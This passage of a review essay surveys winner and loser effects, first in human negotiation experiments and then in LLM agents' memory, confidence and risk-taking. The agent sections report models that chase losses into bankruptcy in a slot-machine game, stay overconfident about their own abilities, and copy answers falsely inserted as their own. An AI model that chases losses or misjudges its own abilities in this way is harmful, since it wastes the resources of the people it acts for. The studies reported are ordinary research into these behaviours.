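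In a study by Oxford and colleagues, winning had no uniform effect on testosterone. Men who won alone had higher levels afterwards than men who won in a team, while the reverse was true among women who did not use hormonal contraceptives. This overall pattern fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), and male winners did not differ clearly from male losers in either type of contest. The study did not follow anyone into a new contest, so it concerns a possible mechanism and can't show that winning affects later success.

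The noise settings are more relevant to bargaining. Among people who competed alone, losers turned the volume up as the match went on and winners turned it down. Losing teams also became more aggressive. A loser effect on assertiveness would have made losers less aggressive. One likely reason is revenge, since losers received eight blasts and winners only two. Participants also faced the same opponent throughout, so the result doesn't show how they would have treated a new one.

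### After a failed negotiation

A negotiation can fail for both sides. *Distributive Spirals* (O'Connor and Arnold, 2001) found that people whose negotiation had ended in impasse planned to share less information and cooperate less the next time. How strongly they reacted depended on their confidence in their own negotiating ability. The title refers to the risk that each failure leads people to treat the next negotiation as a fight over a fixed amount, which makes another failure more likely.

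In a follow-up, *Negotiators' Bargaining Histories and Their Effects on Future Negotiation Performance*, O'Connor, Arnold and Burris (2005) tested whether the spiral affects people's behaviour in the next negotiation as well as their plans. They found that people who had reached an impasse were more likely to reach another one, or to make a deal worth less to the two sides together, even if they had changed partners.

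One impasse leads to another, even with a stranger. The results of this pattern resemble a general loser effect, but a second impasse means at least one party refused to give way. Someone who had become less assertive would be more likely to accept a poor deal than to end up with none.

### One party gains at the other's expense

A better test needs a first round with a clear winner and a clear loser. In an early attempt, Camerer and Loewenstein (1993) had buyers and sellers negotiate a price, told each side the other's reservation value, and then had them negotiate the same sale again. Many pairs who had reached a deal the first time failed to reach one the second time. Apparently, those who had done badly tried to recover their losses, and those who had done well saw no reason to help. However, negotiating skill could have affected both rounds, since weak negotiators were more likely to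 get a poor deal in the first.

In *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations*, Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) imposed the first outcome. Pairs of students in Budapest answered trivia questions and earned money for their combined score. Some pairs split the money equally, while in others the person with more correct answers took all of it. The harder questions made winning largely a matter of luck, and the experimenters broke ties at random.

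The students then answered new questions and negotiated over the new earnings. Each wrote down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands added up to no more than the pot, the pair had a deal; otherwise, both could try once more. After a second failure, the pair lost 20% of the money and a random draw divided the rest.

Across two experiments with 392 participants, 27.7% of the pairs that had previously split money unequally reached an impasse, compared with 7.7% of the pairs that had split it equally. In the second experiment, some earlier winners and losers negotiated with a new partner who had had the opposite outcome with someone else, and only 8.6% of these pairs reached an impasse. Rea (2015) writes in *Conflicting Histories Harm Negotiations, Researchers Say*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, that the person who did worse feels owed something, while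 the person who did better considers the past irrelevant.

### Yielding or resentment

This is different from a loser effect, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose two people would each demand half of a pot if they had no history. A loser effect lowers the earlier loser's demand by l, and a winner effect raises the earlier winner's by w. Together they ask for

(1/2 − l) + (1/2 + w) = 1 + w − l

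of the pot. If l is at least as large as w, the demands fit and the pair agrees, on terms that favour the earlier winner. Now suppose the earlier loser wants compensation c, while the winner still asks for half. The demands add up to 1 + c, and the pair fails.

The impasse rate alone can't show which of these happened, because a winner effect larger than the loser effect would also push the total above 1. Telling them apart requires the individual demands, which Dezső and colleagues report as shares of the pot. The last two columns below cover only people who failed to reach a deal at the first attempt.

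| First-stage outcome | Opening demand | Final demand | Repeated the opening demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to this partner | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| Won against this partner | 54% | 47% | 14% |
| Lost to someone else | 51% | 49% | 28% |
| Won against someone else | 52% | 49% | 24% |
| Split equally with this partner | 51% | 49% | 18% |

The people who had lost to their current partner opened with higher demands than people with an equal history. They were also more than twice as likely to repeat a demand after it failed, even though another failure would cost the pair a fifth of the money. Their partners, who had won earlier, opened almost as high, at 54%. That could be a small opponent-specific winner effect, but most of them then lowered their demands, and their final demands were the lowest of any group.

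The rows for new partners come closest to a test of general effects. People who had lost to someone else opened at 51%, the same as those with an equal history, and people who had beaten someone else opened at 52%. These results show neither a general winner effect nor a general loser effect. With 58 people in each of these groups, though, the experiment could have missed a shift of two or three percentage points. It also compares people who had changed partners with people who hadn't.

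Another reason for caution about the missing loser effect is that a trivia quiz decided mostly by luck gives people almost no information about how well they bargain. If loser effects occur because people revise their estimate of their own ability, losing such a quiz should not produce one, but losing an actual negotiation to a tougher opponent might.

### What the losers thought was fair

The first study gave only indirect evidence that a disagreement about fairness caused the impasses. Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, measured what people thought was fair, and used coin tosses to remove any link with skill. Each of 514 players labelled five simple pictures for a fixed payment. In some pairs of players, one coin toss decided which of the two received the payment. In the others, each player had a separate toss, so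 it was possible for both or neither to be paid. The pairs then did a quiz, learned exactly how much each player had contributed to the joint earnings, and had three attempts to agree on a division.

Among pairs made up of a winner and a loser, 22% reached an impasse after a shared coin toss, compared with 7% when each person had a separate toss. The difference in wealth was the same in both cases, so the impasse rate depended on whether one person had gained at the other's expense.

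Before they bargained, the players stated their own fair share and could earn a bonus for matching the views of judges. The judges were other students who had read about the situation but had no stake in it. The figures below give each loser's or winner's fair share as a percentage of their quiz earnings, so 100% means no compensation.

| Player | Own view | Neutral judges' view |
|---|---|---|
| Loser, shared coin toss | 135% | 154% |
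| Winner, shared coin toss | 101% | 57% |
| Loser, separate coin tosses | 114% | 106% |
| Winner, separate coin tosses | 98% | 96% |

After a shared coin toss, the losers asked for compensation, and neutral judges would have given them even more. The winners' view was furthest from the judges' view. Most of the judges agreed that the losers had a claim, so the losers' assertiveness was more than irritation.

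Pairs were more likely to reach an impasse the more their views of the loser's fair share differed. Dezső and Loewenstein estimate that this difference accounts for about 28% of the effect of a shared history on impasses. They suggest that losing to someone may also make people want to beat that person, which would raise their demands without changing their beliefs about fairness.

Having lost did not by itself make people think they deserved less. When both players in a pair had just lost a payment, they thought on average that their fair share was exactly what they had contributed. Pairs of two winners thought the same, and both kinds of pair reached impasses at similar rates.

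The 2019 study also addresses a limitation of the 2015 study, in which students never saw their partner's demands. In ordinary bargaining, each side sees the other's offers, and *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* describes how negotiators typically match each other's concessions, in smaller and smaller steps, until they agree. Students in the 2015 study could not do this. In the 2019 study, students learned their partner's demand after each failed attempt, yet more than a fifth of the pairs with a shared, unequal history still failed to agree.

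### Leaving, and being known as a loser

Outside the laboratory, people who resent a past deal can often negotiate with someone else. Reb (2008), in *The Influence of Past Negotiations on Negotiation Counterpart Preferences*, had 76 students negotiate a job offer in pairs and then asked whether they wanted to negotiate with the same person again. Students who had gained more were more willing to do so (a correlation of 0.32), largely because they liked the other person more.

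A second experiment in the same paper varied how much room there was for a deal both sides could accept. After a difficult negotiation, people disliked the prospect of meeting their counterpart again, even though the situation had caused the difficulty. This bias disappeared when Reb explained the situation to them. These results affect how to read records of real negotiations, though none of them concerns assertiveness. If unhappy parties leave, the pairs that keep dealing with each other will have fewer grievances, and the records will understate how common resentment is.

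A past loser can also keep losing because new counterparts treat them differently. In five studies with 1,445 participants, Wang and Schmid (2023) found that negotiators with a poor previous deal reached fewer deals and got less value when their new counterparts knew about it. A counterpart who knows that someone accepted a low price last time has reason to offer a low price again, whether or not that person has become less assertive. Experimenters therefore have to hide the earlier result from the new counterpart to isolate a loser effect in bargaining.

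## How a stored record steers an agent's next decision

If an agent's weights are fixed, a past win can affect its next offer only through text that a program wrote, perhaps rewrote, and later put in the context window. Researchers have studied these steps using puzzles, household chores, online shopping, driving and political questions. None of them varied whether agents won or lost a contest, so their studies cover parts of the mechanism behind a possible winner effect, not the effect itself.

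The cardboard agent's note shows what can go wrong. Suppose on Monday the agent asked for 12% off and repeated the demand twice. The supplier mentioned that its warehouse was full, then agreed, provided the buyer collected the goods by Friday.

### Writing the note

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested how well memory systems record facts. They gave six systems long invented conversations with 20 simulated users and compared the stored entries with a list of the facts each system should have kept. One system did not allow this comparison. On the shorter of two test sets, four of the other five captured between 15% and 43% of the facts, and the fifth captured 74%. At most 62% of what any system stored was accurate. Five of the six systems missed more than half of the later changes to facts.

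The conversations also contained false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. The system with the best coverage ignored only 45% of these.

The facts concerned users' jobs, health and tastes, so the percentages may not carry over to bargaining, but the same kinds of error could occur there. The cardboard agent's note might leave out that the warehouse was full. It might record the agent's guess that the supplier feared losing a customer as something the supplier had admitted. If the supplier cancels the order on Wednesday, the note may still describe a win.

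### Turning notes into lessons

Many agents then condense their notes into general lessons, which take up less space and apply to more cases. Monday's note might become "hold firm and suppliers give in", with no mention of the warehouse.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeatedly rewriting stored lessons can do harm even when the experience behind them is sound. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and gave it the correct solutions to turn into lessons. When the model updated its lessons after every puzzle, it could solve only about half of them by the tenth round, but it still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once.

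The researchers also tested restrictions on what each update could do. Accuracy was 43% when the model could rewrite old lessons, 64% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 77% when it just kept the raw solutions. They attribute the lower accuracy partly to lessons losing the conditions under which they hold, as in the full warehouse example.

Later experience can also correct a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tracks the memory of an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After it found such objects in later tasks, its memory listed the moves used in searching as the cause of the early failures. But the memory also lost details of single episodes. A task with a remote control was reduced to one item in a list of completed tasks and then disappeared. A few refusals might likewise correct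 the cardboard agent's rule, but by then the agent may no longer be able to check why Monday's supplier agreed.

### Retrieving a similar case

When an agent faces a new supplier, its memory system looks for similar past cases. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this step in three agents, using GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model in most experiments. One agent wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks.

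The researchers found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This correlation is weak evidence of influence because similar tasks call for similar answers. The researchers also compared running averages, which can rise together over time for unrelated reasons. In a more convincing test, they let the driving agent retrieve the same past cases but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Its performance changed immediately, which shows that the stored answers were influencing the new ones.

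If bargaining agents behave like this, the search rule would determine which opponents a past win affects. A system that searches by supplier name would return Monday's note only for Monday's supplier, so the effect could be opponent-specific. A system that searches by product would return the note for every cardboard supplier, and the effect could become general.

Xiong and colleagues identify two ways experience-following goes wrong. In error propagation, an agent imitates a flawed stored answer and saves the result, which it then imitates in later tasks. In misaligned experience replay, a stored case looks relevant but is a poor guide to the new task. Monday's note would be such a case if Tuesday's supplier had an empty warehouse.

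The researchers then tried different rules for adding and deleting memories. The table gives each agent's success rate.

| Rule for the memory store | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting memories only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
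| The same check, and delete memories that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Adding every record to memory was never better than adding none. Also deleting rarely used memories cut the medical agent's store from 1,012 records to 248 without reducing accuracy. But deletion depended on a good judge of which memories had been useful. When a language model was the judge, deleting the memories it did not judge useful lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%.

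A negotiation has no correct answer to check against, so a company might keep only the records of deals its agent won. Suppose the agent holds firm in ten negotiations and wins five. Its memory then contains five notes about holding firm, all recording successes. An agent that follows these notes would become more assertive because it had won, which meets the definition of a winner effect. It would show no matching loser effect, because its memory contains no losses.

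### Lessons that return after deletion

Suppose a manager deletes an agent's rule "hold firm and suppliers give in". While the rule was in place, the agent held firm in 20 negotiations, and it still has the transcripts. The next time it looks through them for lessons, it finds 20 examples of holding firm and may write the same rule again.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes an agent's actions, those actions enter the record, and the agent derives a new lesson with the same fault from that record. Deleting the first lesson doesn't stop the cycle, because the actions it shaped remain in the transcripts.

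There is suggestive evidence that faulty lessons lead to more faulty lessons. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as faulty if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower in tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from transcripts produced by agents that had retrieved a flagged lesson, by as much as 55 percentage points. But task difficulty could also explain this, because a lesson that agents mostly retrieve for hard tasks will look faulty even if it isn't, and so will the lessons derived from it. The researchers describe the result as an association, not proof of cause.

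Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps transcripts and outcomes but never stores lessons. For each new task, the agent either reads similar past records directly or writes temporary guidance from them, and it discards the guidance afterwards. The guidance can take three forms: patterns of action from past successes, a broader plan based on successes, or warnings drawn from failures. The agent chooses among these four methods by a score:

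score = average past reward on similar tasks + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of similar past attempts the agent consults, n is how many of them used the method in question, and c sets how much the agent explores. The second term favours methods the agent has rarely tried. The reward is the task's outcome minus a small penalty for any extra call to the model.

Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence on household tasks, web shopping and simulated science experiments, with three models. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents using it succeeded in 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only transcripts, 49.0% for those that stored only lessons and 49.3% for those that stored both. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average.

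In a narrower comparison, agents wrote the same kind of guidance and differed only in whether they kept it for later tasks or discarded it. Discarding it raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%. The smallest gain among the four settings was from 92.7% to 96.0%, for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks.

Under this design, the cardboard agent would reread Monday's transcript on Tuesday, including the detail about the full warehouse, and could judge whether the tactic suited the new supplier. Monday's win could still influence the agent because the transcript remains.

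### Positions that shift as text accumulates

Accumulated text can also change a model's stated beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, let them debate or read, and asked the same question again, counting a shift when the model changed sides. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action, such as booking a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

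After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% and 40.0%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political positions after reading long political texts, generally in the direction of the text. The texts were only in the context window, so the models' weights did not change.

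The researchers also tested whether a few relevant passages caused the shifts. When they hid up to 200 of the sentences closest to each question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. The test covered only ten political questions, but it suggests that the general slant of a long text can matter more than any particular argument in it. A long history of hard bargaining might influence an agent in the same way, even if no single note in it contains advice to be tough.

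These shifts concern moral and political positions, not an agent's estimate of its own strength. The gap between what an agent says and what it does also matters in bargaining. An agent might say it has no particular confidence in its position and still open with a higher demand, so researchers need to record its offers as well as its answers.

### Copying without a change in belief

An agent may also repeat a tough or yielding style because its own earlier text contains it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked three models to take sides on 56 controversial claims, then inserted the opposite answer into the conversation. The models switched sides in 28% of replies when the inserted answer appeared as their own earlier reply, even though they had never given it, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's view. Without any insertion, fewer than 5% of replies departed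 from a model's usual side.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs of such copying in models' attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of earlier text as it writes. Each part of a new reply drew heavily on the part at the same position in earlier replies, and the total weight on earlier replies grew as the conversation got longer. Periodically clearing most of the history raised the average score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 54 to 69 across eight tasks. This complicates the case for keeping raw records, because a full transcript preserves the reason Monday's supplier gave in but also gives the model more of its own tough language to copy.

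Reasoning before answering may weaken the influence of a stored record. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in their history. The more errors they planted, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were affected too. But Qwen3 models that reasoned first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

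That protection may not extend to bargaining. A model can recompute a running total, which has one right answer, but many opening demands are defensible. Nam and colleagues tested models on open-ended questions from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only about 8 when one of its replies was repeated five times in the history. GPT-4.1 fell only from 48 to 46, so susceptibility varies a great deal between models.

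Copying could therefore produce something like a winner effect even if the agent's estimate of its own strength hasn't changed. If the cardboard agent would open at 10% with no history but copies Monday's demand of 12%, it has become more assertive. Copying alone would not take it to 15%, though, so a demand that rises after each win would point to another cause.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart after a loss. An agent that copies should repeat a firm style even if it failed last time, while one that revises its estimate should soften. The table shows how each process would change the next opening demand, compared with that of an agent with no record.

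| What the record contains | If the agent copies its style | If it revises its estimate of its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bargaining, then a win | Higher | Higher |
| Firm bargaining, then a loss | Higher | Lower |
| Soft bargaining, then a win | Lower | Higher |
| Soft bargaining, then a loss | Lower | Lower |

Ordinary logs may contain few cases from the two middle rows, where the predictions differ, so a test would need hand-written records of all four kinds.

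## Confidence and risk-taking after wins and losses

A remembered result can affect an agent's assertiveness in two ways besides prompting it to copy its earlier style. It can change the agent's estimate of its chance of success, or how high that chance must be before the agent takes a risk. After a loss, these two changes can have opposite effects on assertiveness. For example, after a bad result on Monday, the cardboard agent might rate its chances lower but still ask for more on Tuesday to make up for what it lost.

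### Learning from good and bad surprises

Psychologists often describe learning from outcomes with this rule:

V′ = V + a(r − V)

V is what the learner expected, r is what it got, and V′ is its new expectation. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far the surprise moves the expectation. Suppose an agent puts its chance of winning at 0.5, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With a = 0.2, a win raises the estimate to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A loss then lowers it to 0.48. (The Beta account of self-estimates is the same rule with a learning rate that shrinks as experience grows.)

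A learner may also have one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested this on Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model, in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*. The model made 96 choices between pairs of slot machines, with its past results listed in the prompt. Its choices best fit rates of 0.86 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. At those rates, a win would raise an agent's estimate from 0.5 to 0.93, and a loss would then lower it only to 0.86.

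More experience would not correct such an agent. *MARGIN*, a paper on the confidence of cooperating AI models, derives where a learner with two fixed rates ends up on average. *MARGIN* (2026) gives this level, for a true chance of success θ, as

a₊θ / (a₊θ + a₋(1 − θ))

where a₊ is the rate for good surprises and a₋ the rate for bad ones. The result equals θ only if the rates are equal. With Claude 1.2's rates, an agent that wins half its contests would come to expect to win 91% of them, and one that wins a quarter would expect 78%.

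The asymmetry depended on how the prompt described the task. When the model also saw what the unchosen machine would have paid, it learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. When the prompt said that "someone else" had played, the model learned equally from good and bad results. If the same holds for contests, an agent that reads "you won" in its notes might respond differently from one that reads otherwise identical notes about another agent's win.

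Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, gives a reason to doubt the fitted rates. An unbiased Bayesian learner changes its estimates less as evidence accumulates, so it switches between options less often. A learner that discounts bad news also switches less, so fitting two constant rates to the unbiased learner makes it look biased. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks to play such games almost optimally and found the same asymmetries in the networks' fitted rates. They conclude that asymmetric learning can be rational, but the fitting method may have created some of the asymmetry.

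A more direct measure, which needs no fitted rates, is how often a model switches options after a loss and after a win. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) counts these switches, but the counts alone don't distinguish a model that ignores losses from one that simply repeats its last choice.

Later studies of other kinds of judgment don't support a general bias towards good news. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models revised their estimates more when a patient's condition worsened than when it improved by a matching amount. The difference remained after correcting for how much room each estimate had to move. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model with an ideal Bayesian observer. Advice that contradicted the model's answer moved its confidence about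 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far.

Models also differ before they receive any feedback. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 models overestimated the probability of good outcomes relative to bad ones, while the other two, both from Anthropic, showed the opposite bias. Although none of these three studies gave a model a win or loss of its own, their results make it unsafe to assume that the 2024 asymmetry applies to bargaining agents, or even that it would have the same direction.

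### Nine contracts in a row

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) examined how a model's own successes and failures affect its willingness to take on work. Each model was offered nine programming contracts in sequence. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. Its earlier decisions, solutions and results stayed in the context window.

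For most of the models, the researchers built the contracts from tasks that every model had solved and tasks that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so success on the early contracts did not predict whether the next task was solvable, much as in an experiment that assigns wins at random. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that judged its own ability perfectly would accept half of them and earn 50 cents per offer.

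All the models were overconfident at the start and still overconfident after nine offers, but their decisions came to differ. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat and was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, so its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end.

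A small fall in confidence can cause a large fall in acceptance if a model accepts only when its estimated chance of success, p, is above some threshold. If success earns $1 and failure loses $1, the expected profit is 2p − 1 dollars, so a model indifferent to risk should accept whenever p is above 50%. The models were averse to risk, so their thresholds were higher. If a model's threshold is 80%, lowering its estimate from 85% to 75% turns an acceptance into a refusal. Barkan and colleagues found that such thresholds predicted the models' decisions well.

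The models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Most of the extra profit came from declining more contracts, which let them use the judgment they already had.

This greater caution resembles a loser effect on assertiveness, but the experiment doesn't establish one. The instructions told models that a failed contract "indicates that you were overconfident" and that they should be more careful in future, so some of the change may be obedience. The published results compare early and late offers, averaged over all histories, so they don't show how a model behaved after a win compared with after a loss. The models were also attempting programming tasks, not facing an opponent that could give way.

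Confidence can also rise without a win. In another experiment in the same paper, models worked on long programming tasks and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although nobody had told them whether their work was correct. A study that tracks confidence over a series of negotiations would therefore need a comparison group that works just as long but never learns its results.

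### A slot machine and a record of losses

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found a very different response to losing. Six models started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each dollar bet lost an average of 10 cents (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10), so the best decision was to stop at once. The prompt listed the results so far and let the model bet again or stop.

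In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its stake, from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games under each rule, across 32 versions of the prompt. With fixed bets, models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of their games. When they chose their stakes, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5% for Gemma 2 9B to 72% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The bet-to-balance ratio, the share of its money that a model staked, also changed between rounds. When models could choose how much to bet, the ratio rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. When the bet was fixed, the ratio rose by 10% after a loss and could not rise after a win.

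At first sight, models took more risk after both kinds of result. Two features of the measure make this hard to judge.

The ratio rises after a loss even if the model doesn't change its bet. A player with $100 who bets $30 and loses has $70 left. Another $30 bet is 43% of the balance instead of 30%, so the ratio has also risen by 43%. In general, if a player stakes a share s of its balance, loses and repeats the bet, the ratio rises by s / (1 − s). For a $10 bet from $100 that is 11%, close to the 10% that Lee and colleagues found with fixed bets. Models with free bets staked roughly 30% of their balance on average, so much of the 58% could come from this arithmetic. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the figure as a measure of exposure to risk, not of pure escalation.

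The measure also counts every fall in the ratio as zero. Suppose a model raises its ratio by 56% after half its wins and lowers it by 56% after the other half. The true average change is zero, but the measure gives 28%, the published figure for wins. Some of the increases after wins must be real, because a win enlarges the balance and the ratio rises only if the bet grows by a larger percentage. But the average doesn't show whether winning made the models bolder overall. A better measure would include decreases and compare the dollar bets of models with the same balance after a win and after a loss.

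### Betting on after a loss

Another experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gives clearer evidence about losing. The researchers gave the model a little more freedom in each condition and recorded how often it went bankrupt.

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenters, at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
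| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

The model's bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when it could change its bet each round, even though its average bet was smaller. It went bankrupt because it kept playing. Smaller bets may have helped it continue, since a player that has lost $37 of its $100 can lose that amount only once more.

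The size of this effect depended heavily on the model. In a separate comparison, letting models revise their bets raised Llama's bankruptcy rate from 6% to 82%, but Gemma's only from 1% to 15%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt under the same prompt, whether or not they could revise their bets. Telling the models that players lose money on average, and that stopping immediately is best, cut Llama's bankruptcy rate with revisable bets from 82% to 47%.

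Copying explains little of this. The researchers put a sample game in the prompt, in which the player bet either cautiously or more and more boldly. For the three models accessed through an API, each tested with fixed and freely chosen bets, the bold example clearly raised the bankruptcy rate in only one of the six cases. But the sample game was not the model's own, and a model might copy its own play more readily.

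Self-set goals had a larger effect. In a related investment game, telling models to choose their own target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. By a strict count, models raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of these games, and almost never when the prompt did not mention a target. After falling to $70, GPT-4o-mini cited "the need to recover from the previous loss" and aimed for $100, its starting amount.

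### The opposite of a loser effect

Animals such as the rivulus back down more readily after a loss, whereas a model that keeps betting or raises its bets after losing does the opposite.

One reason for the difference is that an animal learns something about its strength from losing a fight, whereas a gambler learns nothing about the next bet from losing the last one. A player that knows the odds has no reason to revise its estimate of them, but the way it values the possible outcomes may change. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises prospect theory, the standard explanation for people. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to avoid risk when ahead of it and seek risk when behind. A gambler who has fallen from $100 to $80 may take a bad bet because winning could bring back the $20, whereas stopping makes the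 loss final.

An agent takes a risk when its estimated chance of success exceeds some threshold. A loser effect that comes from an agent revising its view of its own ability lowers the estimate, while loss-chasing lowers the threshold. In the contract experiment, the models' estimates generally fell with experience. Most models were also less averse to risk once they had lost more than $2, which corresponds to a lower threshold, but they never became risk-seeking. In this experiment, the fall in confidence outweighed the greater tolerance for risk.

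*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) gives further evidence that an earlier gain or loss can affect an agent's decisions independently of its expectations. Its trading agents were more likely to sell assets that had gained value than assets that had lost value, a well-known habit of human investors. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the price changes the agents expected. This is part of the mechanism behind loss-chasing, since the agents held on to losing positions rather than making new bets.

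After a bad deal, the cardboard agent would open with a softer demand if it had lost confidence and a tougher one if it was chasing its losses. If half of a company's agents softened their demands and half toughened them, the average demand might not change, and a study that reported only averages would miss both effects. Researchers could separate the two by asking each agent to estimate its chance of success before it makes an offer. An agent that reports lower confidence but demands more is not showing a loser effect.

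A similar reversal occurred in the human bargaining experiments, where people who had lost a payment to their partner demanded more from that partner. Slot machine players have no partner to seek compensation from, so the gambling results can't show how an agent would treat the supplier that beat it, or a new supplier.

### Stable risk profiles in poker

Differences in how models approach risk can be mistaken for effects of winning. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six leading models play Texas Hold'em poker in blocks of 100 hands. They recorded how often each model chose to put money into a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared.

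When every player was the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered only about 18% to 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. These differences were larger than the variation between blocks. When the six models played each other, four kept much the same style, but GPT-5.4, already the most aggressive, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious, both became more so.

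GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands in mixed play and Gemini 8%, compared with about 17% each if all six had done equally well. A log of these games would show one player that kept winning and kept pressing. Yet the models saw only the current state of the game, with no account of earlier hands, so a remembered victory can't explain the pattern. It comes from lasting differences between the models and from how their styles interact. (A high share of hands won doesn't necessarily mean a high profit, because pots differ in size.)

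*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found similar stability in a simpler betting task. People bet more when the odds improved, while most of the models kept to their usual level, about 90% of the maximum or available stake for two of them and below 50% for another.

The poker study also tested how models play when they are short of chips. Rong and colleagues cut one model's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 and left the other players' chips unchanged. Most models entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini hardly changed. The researchers found no general tendency to gamble desperately when resources ran low.

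This seems to contradict the slot-machine results, but the prompts differed. The slot-machine prompt listed each loss, and some versions told the model to pursue a target. In the poker study, the experimenters gave the players few chips, and the prompt described no earlier losses. A low balance may not produce loss-chasing without a record of losing. The poker models were also newer and more capable, which could equally explain the difference. Giving the same poker players a history of lost hands, with the cards and chips unchanged, would test whether the record matters.

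### Anger as a carried-over state

A defeat can leave a person in a mood that affects their next decision. Emotional text in a language model's context window could have a similar effect. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to imagine and describe a scene that would evoke a given emotion, without naming the emotion, and left the description in the conversation.

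The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, which consists of 100 choices among four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per card but lose money overall because of large penalties, and the other two pay $50 per card and make money overall. To make money, a player has to learn to choose the $50 decks. Each of the four models was built into three kinds of agent that used past results in different ways.

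Emotion had no consistent effect on the average quality of the agents' choices, but anger changed how some of them behaved. In an agent that wrote itself notes about strategy, anger made GPT-oss-20b less likely to correct its course when its first 20 choices had been poor. In an agent that saw only a list of past results, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made GPT-oss-20b explore more and settle later.

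Anger made some agents less responsive to their losses, which could help loss-chasing continue, but the direction of the effect varied with the model and its memory design. The researchers induced the emotion once, before the first card, so the study doesn't show that losing itself produces anger. Ho and colleagues suggest adding or removing emotional memories after particular wins and losses to see which memories affect later choices.

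## What long histories do in repeated games between agents

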